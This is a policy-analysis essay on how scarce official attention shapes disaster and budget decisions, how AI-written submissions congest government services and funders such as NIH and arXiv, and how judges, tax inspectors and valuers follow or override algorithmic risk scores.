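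However, voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, won the president's party no extra votes, although clearing debris is at least as visible as sending payments. Voters may therefore care more about receiving money themselves than about dramatic events. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage that could settle the question. They also could not tell whether voters would reward prevention paid to individuals, such as a grant to raise a house above flood level, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

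Visible disasters can also increase spending on prevention. In January 2005 experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not protect the county.

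Such support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, so the true fall was probably smaller, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

### A red flag on a dashboard

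An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, tested the effect of salience inside a government department. Researchers randomly chose 18 of 35 districts, where the province replaced paper inspection forms for rural clinics with a smartphone app. Inspectors recorded which staff were present, and the app sent the results to an online dashboard for senior health officials.

*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) found that the app by itself had little lasting effect. After six months, 52% of clinics in the app districts had been inspected in the previous month, compared with 26% elsewhere. After a year the figures were 34% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff attendance did not clearly improve.

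The dashboard also highlighted a report in red if the inspector found three or more of a clinic's seven staff absent, a threshold only the research team knew. A clinic with three absences is only slightly worse than one with two, so a sharp difference in what happened next would suggest that officials were responding to the colour. The researchers then sent their own staff on unannounced visits and found that flagging raised the share of clinics with a doctor present from 23.6% to 41.3%. They found no similar jump between clinics with one and two absences, or between those with three and four, where the colour did not change.

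The result comes from 112 clinics and loses statistical significance when the comparison includes clinics further from the threshold. Attendance by other staff did not change. Callen and colleagues could not observe what officials did about the flags, although their government partners thought most of the effect came from verbal reprimands to doctors.

Officials could see the absence figures whether or not a report was red. By choosing the threshold, the designers influenced which clinics came under pressure, though officials kept all their authority. This was a distraction by the definitions used here, but apparently a useful one, since more doctors came to work. With a badly chosen threshold, officials could have pursued missing paperwork instead. Of the three studies, this one is closest to the situation of an agency with an AI system, because the agency's own software did the highlighting.

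### Budgets that barely move and then jump

Scarce attention may also explain a pattern in whole national budgets. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the punctuated equilibrium theory of policy, which starts from the idea that politics is usually stable but occasionally produces large departures from the past (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006, *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*).

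Jones and Baumgartner (2005) trace this to the way governments handle information. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so they give most programmes roughly last year's budget plus a little, even as evidence of a problem builds up. When an issue becomes urgent enough to reach the top of the agenda, it receives disproportionate attention, and its budget may jump. For example, a flood agency might receive ten annual warnings about a weakening dam and raise its maintenance budget by 2% each time, then double the budget after the dam leaks on camera.

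The theory predicts how the sizes of budget changes will be distributed. If officials made steady, small adjustments, the changes would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which moderate changes are common and huge ones almost never happen. Disproportionate attention produces a taller peak and fatter tails, with more tiny changes, more huge ones and fewer moderate ones.

Real budgets usually change modestly from year to year, but occasionally they jump. Baumgartner (2012) plotted annual changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority were between −5% and +15%, but some increases were so large that he grouped them together at +150%. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found a common pattern in many Western democracies. They attribute this pattern to how people and organisations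 process information, and the differences between countries to their institutions.

Budget changes can also have fat tails when nobody overreacts to events. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, points out that public opinion and other inputs to policy vary more in some periods than in others. Suppose officials respond in proportion to events, and budget changes have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in nine years out of ten and 30 points in a turbulent tenth year. Changes of more than 30 points from the average will then happen about 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% under a single normal distribution with the same overall spread.

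We also can't tell from fat tails in budget changes whether the money went to the right place. California's borrowing for levees, for example, was a sudden jump that paid for prevention.

The distribution could still help test Sahoo's prediction. If AI helps officials notice problems early and respond steadily, agencies that adopt it should have fewer extreme budget changes than similar agencies facing the same events, but if salience capture occurs, they should have more.

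### Would a government's AI chase headlines?

A social media company earns money from advertising, so it profits from holding people's attention. A vendor of flood software profits when the agency renews its contract, so it has a reason to please the officials who use the product, which is different from keeping them outraged.

An AI system can still pick up a bias toward visible events from its data. A system that scans the news to detect disasters will find less about droughts than about earthquakes, because of the bias in coverage that Fetzer and Garg measured. If developers train a triage tool on the files that earlier ministers chose to open, it will learn to predict those choices, including any preference for televised floods.

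AI summaries carry a related risk because they determine which parts of a long file the decision-maker sees. Park had language models rank the interests of different stakeholders in experiments and found that the vendors' alignment training changed whose interests came first. Commercial systems can therefore favour some concerns over others, but Park's results do not show that they favour dramatic events.

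Visible events are more likely to draw money away from larger risks through the minister's voters and their social media feeds, since voters can punish a minister who followed a neutral briefing. Sahoo's argument is most convincing here because it no longer depends on a fault in the agency's software.

AI could instead correct the bias by ranking problems by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose one valley flooded last week and has a 2% chance of another flood next year that would cost $20 million. A second valley has not flooded for forty years but has a 5% chance of a flood next year that would cost $100 million. The expected harm is $0.4 million in the first valley and $5 million in the second. Software that ranks by expected harm will give the second valley priority, even if the recent flood gets more television coverage.

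Software can also draw attention to problems that produce no visible event. DHIS2, the organisation behind a health data system used in Pakistan, describes a remote clinic that recorded no births for two weeks. A newspaper would be unlikely to report this, but officials investigated the gap in the records and found that faulty equipment had put the labour room out of service. This is the organisation's own account, and the system need not involve AI.

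Governments have begun to use AI for some of this monitoring. The Balochistan Health Department's *Declarations of the Health Leadership Conference for DHOs DSMs* (2026) ordered health facilities in another Pakistani province to enforce AI-based attendance checks and deduct pay from absent staff. The order does not measure results. The Punjab experiment suggests that such alerts can change what officials do, but its dashboard used a simple count, so the experiment did not test whether AI can identify the most harmful problems.

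A ranking by expected harm is likely to be least reliable for rare and slow risks, the same ones that visible events supposedly draw money away from. AI systems have earned their good forecasting records mostly on questions that resolve within months. For a dam expected to fail once in a thousand years, forecasters have almost no opportunity to check whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 1%, a difference that changes the expected harm tenfold.

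Even if risks were ranked correctly, voters would still reward politicians for disaster relief. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may ignore preparedness partly because they never see the damage that would have happened without it. An AI system could estimate after each storm how much damage a wall had prevented, which would give politicians something to take credit for. But AI systems have not yet been shown to make such causal estimates well, and the politicians who built the wall would benefit from a high estimate.

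### Setting money aside for prevention

Sahoo proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of prevention agencies. Only a supermajority could change these budgets, and governments could not use the money for emergencies. This would be a transformation, because whoever is in charge during a crisis could no longer divert the money. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach a point after about 18 years when they can no longer recover their ability to decide. Protected budgets delay that point to 38 years, while formal channels for contesting AI decisions, combined with minimum budgets weighted by impact, delay it only to 25. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real budgets.

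American disaster programmes offer some evidence, mostly about what happens when funding for prevention isn't firmly protected. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Communities valued it, and between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only a hint that voters can reward prevention, because the counties may have differed in other ways. In February 2001 the new Bush administration cancelled the programme, although it had its own grants and local support. An earthquake struck the Seattle area the same day, and some people there credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

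Long projects are vulnerable too. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on New Orleans's flood defences and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina hit.

A protected budget also needs a careful definition of prevention. Between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, federal preparedness spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person if the total includes grants to fire departments, most of which related to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without those grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. If a law had protected "preparedness" in general, spending on the latest visible threat could have doubled the protected budget while the money for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by two thirds.

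The main objection to protected budgets is that they protect wasteful spending, a drawback Sahoo accepts. Money stays in the prevention fund even when disaster victims need it more. Managers with a guaranteed budget have less reason to drop bad projects, and once the agency has built the most useful walls, a fixed budget will pay for less useful ones. A supermajority rule makes such mistakes hard to correct.

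This problem is less serious when the fund is small. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending one more dollar per American on preparedness, about $291 million in total, would have produced a net gain of roughly $4 billion at the average return of $15 per dollar. If the extra spending were only a fifth as effective, each dollar would still save $3. Even with the increase, the government would spend more than ten times as much on relief as on preparedness. A small protected fund is therefore much easier to defend than a large permanent share of the budget. A legislature could also require each project to pass a cost-benefit test, and could let unspent money carry over so that managers would not need to spend it on poor projects before the year ends.

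Rules for using the fund in an emergency are harder to set. If nobody can withdraw from it, people may go without shelter while money for future walls sits in an account. But if a legislature can release the money by an ordinary vote, members will face that vote during a televised disaster, when the pressure to spend on relief is strongest.

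## What cheap machine-written submissions do to institutions that must read them

People who write to a flood agency also take up its attention. Towns apply for flood walls, residents object to a planned reservoir, and households appeal rejected claims. Writing these documents used to take time and some skill, which limited how many the agency received. A chatbot can now draft any of them in a minute for almost nothing, but the agency still has to read them.

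Suppose an application for a $1 million grant takes $20,000 of a town's staff time to write. A town with a serious flood risk thinks it has a 20% chance of success, worth $200,000, so it applies. A town with a slight risk puts its chance at 1%, worth $10,000, and doesn't apply. If software cuts the cost of applying to $500, both towns apply. The agency then has more to read and can no longer tell much about a town's risk from whether it applied.

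### A queue that is almost full

Delays grow much faster than the number of applications. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random. If an office can decide an average of 100 cases a week, the average time from arrival to decision in this model is 1 ÷ (100 − weekly arrivals) weeks.

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
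|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |

If an office can process 100 cases a week, an increase from 80 to 99 arrivals a week adds 24% to its workload but multiplies the average time a case spends there by 20, because the office has almost no spare capacity to catch up after a busy week. Above 100 arrivals a week, the backlog keeps growing. At 120, it grows by about 20 cases a week and passes 1,000 within a year, at which point a new case waits more than ten weeks.

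Longer submissions have the same effect because they reduce capacity. If each case takes 20% longer to read, the office can decide only about 83 a week, and the original 80 arrivals take six times as long as before. By the same formula, raising capacity from 100 to 119 would bring the office with 99 arrivals back to its old speed.

Real offices move urgent cases forward, borrow staff and skim. Skimming keeps the queue short, but the decisions get worse.

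### What officials have counted

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for surges in AI-written submissions to government services in 12 countries. From 2,288 candidate services, it kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of these cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants became more likely to win.

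These attributions are weak evidence that AI caused the surges. An official may recognise a chatbot's prose without knowing whether the sender would have written anyway, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Britain's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) also attributes the rise to housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

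Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far as moderate. In nearly all their cases, people had a chatbot write the text and then did the rest themselves. AI agents that find a benefit, fill in the form and follow up would remove that effort, so more capable systems may cause more strain than these cases suggest.

Some of the new demand comes from people with valid claims who were put off by the forms. Their applications can strain budgets as well as lengthen queues, because governments often plan on the assumption that many eligible people won't apply. If 60% of eligible households claim a benefit and the rest begin to, its cost rises by two thirds even though every claim is genuine.

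### When a good proposal stops meaning much

Congestion at least shows up in the backlog. An office can lose information without noticing, because the applications look better than ever.

In economics, a costly signal is an action that is informative because good candidates find it more worthwhile than weak ones do. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether written job applications were costly signals and whether AI changed that. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short proposal.

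The study used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted its job post, based on nine questions such as whether the worker had understood the task. It used click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before ChatGPT, workers who took more time wrote better-tailored proposals, and the same pattern held among a single worker's applications. A proposal one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $15, and better proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

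The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 afterwards, a smaller share of the total.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because real proposals in 2024 still had some influence on employers. In the simulation, employers relied more on price, and more able workers tended to charge more. The real data don't clearly show that shift. The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, but that share would tend to fall anyway because there were twice as many bidders.

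Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers. A research funder or flood agency that pays fixed grants would not get that discount. However, the workers' proposals averaged about 90 words and took a minute or two to write, whereas a grant application contains a plan that reviewers can judge on its merits. Machine writing therefore probably destroys less of the information in a grant application.

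### Caps at NIH and arXiv

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, responded by accepting at most six applications per investigator per calendar year, starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, with exceptions for training and conference grants. In its Federal Register notice (2025), reproduced by FR Tracker, NIH said that few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, but that rapid submission by one person could unfairly strain the review process. It cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications. NIH also refuses to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, according to guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*.

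Few people exceeded the limit, so the cap deals with extreme cases and does little about a rise spread across all applicants. It does restore some information, because an investigator with 40 drafts has to choose six and probably knows better than any reviewer which are serious.

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In that last month its staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the rule a stopgap.

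Submissions rose again in October, up 4% from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap did not bring the total down, though one month can't show whether submissions would have risen more without it. The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large teams could get around the cap by taking turns, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors.

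Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the cap on the hours its volunteer moderators have, so their time now determines how much science enters the record. A researcher whose AI tools produce a sound result every week must hold most of them back, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. But moderators' time was scarce before the cap too, and without a limit, prolific submitters would use more of it and everyone else would wait longer. Counting rejected papers also gives authors a reason to check their work before submitting. The objection will become stronger if AI makes good papers as easy to produce as bad ones, because a cap limits both equally.

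### Whom each response shuts out

Every way of shortening the queue keeps somebody out, and it is often not the people who caused the problem.

| Response | Whom it tends to shut out | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | People with many good submissions | Teams whose members take turns |
| Fee | People and small towns short of money | Firms that expect a large payout |
| Identity check | People without accepted documents or digital skills | Thousands of real people, each with a chatbot |
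| Lottery | Strong applicants who are unlucky | Anyone able to enter many times |
| AI reader | People whose case is unusual or oddly written | Applicants who test their drafts on similar software |

Fees and other obstacles are popular because they are quick to introduce. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to an energy policy consultation by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. They warn that these measures hurt poorer and less digitally skilled people most, including some who have only recently become able to write an effective claim with AI's help. A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee if the agency returned it for every genuine submission, but poor households would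 still have to pay it upfront.

Identity checks work best with caps, because a cap does little if one person can apply under fifty names. Neither measure limits the length of a submission, such as a 200-page complaint. In June 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission advised people to send something short and to the point (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). A strict page limit would do more to keep submissions short, but it could hurt people with complicated cases.

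If reviewers can no longer tell from written proposals which applicants are better, choosing by reading them is already partly a lottery, with the added expense of review. A funder could instead reject proposals that fail a basic check and draw lots among the rest. It would also need to cap the number of entries per applicant, because each extra entry would raise that applicant's chance of winning. Where reviewers can still tell strong plans from weak ones, a lottery would waste their judgment.

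An obvious response to AI-written submissions is to use AI to read them. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, for example to sort comments on British planning proposals and to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. Most of these tools handle a single step. A system that condenses 10,000 comments into two pages meets Herbert Simon's test of absorbing more information than it puts out, and it can add the capacity needed to work through the queue.

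Reading submissions faster does not restore the lost signal, though. Galdin and Silbert used an AI reader to score about 1.6 million proposals, and on a small sample its scores matched a person's at least as closely as two people's scores matched each other. It could still recognise a well-tailored proposal in 2024, but by then such a proposal revealed little about the worker. To recover that information, an AI reader would have to check something the applicant can't produce with a chatbot, such as a record of finished projects or the height of the river. Relying on past records, however, favours people who have already had a chance to build one and can exclude those who haven't.

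### When the institution selects differently

At first, a flood of submissions distracts staff. They spend the week on long complaints and have less time for everything else, but the same people still decide by the same criterion. Asking for shorter letters does not change who decides or what criterion they use.

Machine-written submissions transform an institution when it copes with them by changing how it selects. NIH's cap on applications is a mild example, because reviewers now choose among the ideas that investigators submit under a limit. SocArXiv, a site for social science papers, went further in November 2025. For about three months it turned away most papers about AI models and the future of AI, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). During that time, a good paper could be rejected because of its topic. A lottery would change the criterion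 for selection, and an AI reader that discards submissions before anyone sees them would change which ones people can choose from.

An institution can also change how it selects proposals without announcing a new rule. A reviewer who has 60 proposals and time to read 17 may start with those from familiar universities, and after a few rounds reputation becomes the criterion in practice. An agency could test for this by having staff read a random sample of the discarded proposals in full and record how many they would have funded.

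The flood agency could make its first cut without applications. It already has gauges, maps and damage records, so it could rank every valley by expected harm and invite the most endangered towns to apply. This transformation would help towns that would not have applied on their own, but it would also make the agency depend on its own data, which may not show a blocked culvert that residents have complained about for years. Schmitz and colleagues note that redesigns on this scale can take years, while a fee can start almost at once. An agency that waits until its queue is full will therefore probably choose the fee.

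## What officials do with advice more accurate than their own judgement

Software can also advise on single cases. Suppose it advises an engineer at the flood agency to reject a town's proposed wall. She knows that the town's main culvert is blocked, which the system's data don't show. She also knows that the mayor will complain if the agency turns the town down. Overriding the recommendation is more likely to improve the decision if she does it because of the culvert than if she does it to avoid the mayor's complaint.

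### How often an override can help

The more accurate a system is, the fewer mistakes officials can correct by overriding it. Suppose 100 decisions each have a right answer, yes or no, and all mistakes are equally serious. If the system gets 90 right, an official who overrides 18 recommendations has to catch nine of its ten mistakes just to keep the total at 90, because every other override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An official who picked the 18 at random would correct about two mistakes and introduce about 16, lowering the total to about 76. If the system gets 98 right, an official who overrides more than four recommendations will lower the total even if they correct both of its mistakes.

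Overriding more accurate advice can still be worthwhile when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If missing a weak dam is 50 times as bad as inspecting a sound one, an engineer who orders 40 inspections against the system's advice does more good than harm even if only one of the 40 dams is weak. A well-designed system would already allow for this difference, but officials can't assume that theirs does.

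### Risk scores in court

Much of the evidence on officials overriding advice comes from American criminal courts, and nearly all of it involves tools far simpler than current AI. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places the judge sees a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, typically by adding up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests.

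*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated what an algorithm could achieve if it chose whom to detain. The simulation suggested that crime could fall by up to 24% without any increase in the jail population, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). That estimate assumes that the algorithm's choice is final, but in practice judges make the final decision.

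In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and recommended against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. Within months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges had gradually returned to their earlier habits.

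Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores fell just above and below the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, although fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to prison received one. Jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, but the total stayed about the same. Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

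The treatment of young offenders explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more often, so age counts heavily in the score, but judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges' leniency looks like an error if preventing crime is the only goal, but judges may also consider blame when sentencing.

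Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges within Virginia also varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether they should use them. Some scepticism was reasonable. Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, later co-wrote an assessment of algorithms in criminal justice, which found that they had often helped less than people hoped and that some were no more accurate than judges.

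### Outcomes nobody can observe

To tell whether a judge was right to override a recommendation, researchers need to know what would have happened if the judge had followed it. They can't observe this for people in jail, who have no opportunity to miss court or commit a crime outside.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80, or 15%, miss court or get arrested again. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would detain ten people the judge released and release ten the judge detained. Suppose four of the ten it would detain were among the 12 who missed court or were rearrested, which leaves eight among the other 70. Nobody knows how the ten newly released people would have behaved. The algorithm's rate would be 8 in 80, or 10%, if none of them had missed court or been rearrested, and 18 in 80, or 22.5%, if all of them had. The records are therefore consistent with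 the algorithm being either much better or much worse than the judge.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Some outcomes were missing, and filling them in with the best and worst possibilities gave a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

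Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Judges on a given shift therefore saw a similar mix of defendants on average, and the lenient judges' cases show how defendants whom stricter judges would have detained behave when released. Suppose judges who release 80% of defendants with low scores see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% if the algorithm released everyone with a low score. Repeating this for other score cutoffs gives the algorithm's expected results at different release rates. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge did not count as inaccurate merely for being strict or lenient.

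The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. Their decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. Extending the line to 100% is the weakest part of the method, but the results were similar when the researchers drew the line in other ways or looked at only one type of misconduct.

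The remaining tenth of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups.

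The weaker judges also reacted more to visible events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct. This is lower than the 90% figure but does not contradict it, because the 20% figure is a minimum and comes from a different test in a different city.

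### Tax offices and inspectors

The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes a survey in which 80% of tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so. Their experience shows that a recommendation can fail even when no official disagrees with it.

In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) measured what was achieved by the flags from the accurate fraud-detection model that Bullock and colleagues describe. They held back a random group of firms in an Indian state from inspection. Inspecting the others did not significantly increase the number of registrations the state cancelled or the tax it recovered.

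Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias as well as the department's poor follow-up. The International Growth Centre adds that audit teams were short of resources, and that the model had learned to detect proxies for fraud that did not quite match the legal grounds on which officials could act. An accurate flag also achieves nothing if the department would have cancelled the firm's registration anyway.

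Flagging likely fraud can help governments recover money or catch more fraud when officials act on the flags. Ecuador's tax authority identified the clients of "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell false deductions, and within three months those clients made $20.6 million in back payments. The clients were probably easier to collect from than the ghost firms, which may have had no money or premises. In Paraguay, results from a customs algorithm suggest that inspectors could find fraud in 73% of the shipments they open, up from 18%, with about 70% fewer full inspections. They would find about 22 frauds in 30 inspections, instead of 18 in 100.

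In Senegal, officials had good reason to prefer their own judgement. Inspectors chose half of a year's tax audits, and the other half came from a transparent risk formula. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the formula's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. They also cost more relative to what they recovered and did not reduce corruption. Even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately, so the inspectors apparently knew things about firms that the data did not show. The low completion rate therefore may not mean that they were protecting their territory. Early results in *How To Target Enforcement* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Ferreira, 2021) suggested that inspectors recovered more partly because they chose larger firms.

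Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found the opposite in *Discretion versus algorithms*, a study of property valuation in Dakar, Senegal. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties to two methods. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials estimated each property's value during a visit. In the other half, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and details that officials recorded. For the second group, they later tested a version of the algorithm that used only remote data. They checked all three methods against certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

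| Valuation method | Average error compared with officials' | Effective tax rate on the most valuable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | – | 1.7% |
| Algorithm using officials' details | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Algorithm using remote data only | 56% smaller | 6.6% |

The tax code implied a rate of 8.6% on the most valuable fifth of properties, but officials undervalued these homes so badly that their owners paid a lower rate than the 3.8% paid by owners of the cheapest fifth. The algorithm did better without the details officials entered because some were wrong. Even if an institution stops officials from overriding a system, their mistakes can still affect it through the data they enter.

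The two Senegalese results differ partly because the property algorithm could learn from 4,916 professional valuations, while no one had comparable figures for how much tax each firm evaded. The audit formula therefore relied largely on international practice. It was also judged against highly skilled tax officials.

In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser and colleagues tested two algorithms, one much simpler than the other, for choosing which restaurants to inspect in Boston. Both predicted violations considerably better than the existing method, but the department's decisions did not improve because inspectors often overrode the rankings. They did so partly to serve the department's other aims, but did not get better results. Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority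 over whom to visit.

### Knowledge, error or a different goal

These studies support three explanations for why officials override advice. Officials may have useful information that the system lacks, they may be wrong, or they may want something the system does not measure. An institution should keep overrides based on good information and discourage mistaken ones. If officials are pursuing a different goal, somebody has to decide whether that goal is legitimate.

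Error is the best-supported explanation for the overrides in the bail study. The law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar whatever the defendant's race, age or education and however severe the charge. It is hard to think of a permitted goal that would justify overrides no better than random. A difference in goals explains more in Virginia, where leniency towards the young followed a consistent and long-standing principle. Useful information best explains the success of Senegal's tax inspectors and of the best tenth of bail judges.

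Researchers can sometimes separate these explanations by asking officials for estimates that won't affect any decision. Knebelmann and colleagues asked officials to estimate property values from photographs. The officials undervalued expensive homes in this test too, although they had no owner to please or bribe to gain. This suggests a lack of knowledge more than corruption.

Motives can also overlap. Officials valued the same pictured house 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. People in Dakar regard retirees as vulnerable, so the officials may have meant to be kind, but retirees in the study had neither lower incomes nor cheaper homes. If so, the officials were pursuing a different goal because of a mistaken belief.

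If the flood agency's engineers record their own estimates before they see the system's, the agency can use those records as a similar test. An engineer whose estimate is wrong needs better information, but one whose estimate matches the system's and who still approves a poor scheme is probably responding to something else, perhaps the mayor's complaints.

More capable AI should weaken the case for some overrides based on private information. The bail algorithm was a simple points system. Much of the extra information judges had was in a written report, including notes on mental illness and homelessness, which a current language model could read. The report would not include facts that nobody has written down, such as the blocked culvert. Reading it also would not settle how lenient a court should be with a 19-year-old, because that depends on values as well as prediction.

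### Following advice for the wrong reasons

Officials also follow advice that adds nothing to what they know. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk predictions when a reform in June 2011 added a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of learning the risk.

Albright compared defendants whose scores now brought a lenient recommendation with those whose scores did not. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for defendants at low or moderate risk. Some of this increase came about because the reform also required judges to look at the scores, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the cases in which they had not, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased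 lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

The recommendation affected decisions even when judges could have learned almost nothing new from the score. Among people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation.

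Stevenson and Doleac suspected something similar in Virginia, which had introduced a separate score for sex offenders. The score could only justify longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell on average. Several judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have given them political cover to be lenient. However, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores can also misrepresent risk in ways that damage the standing of the officials who use them.

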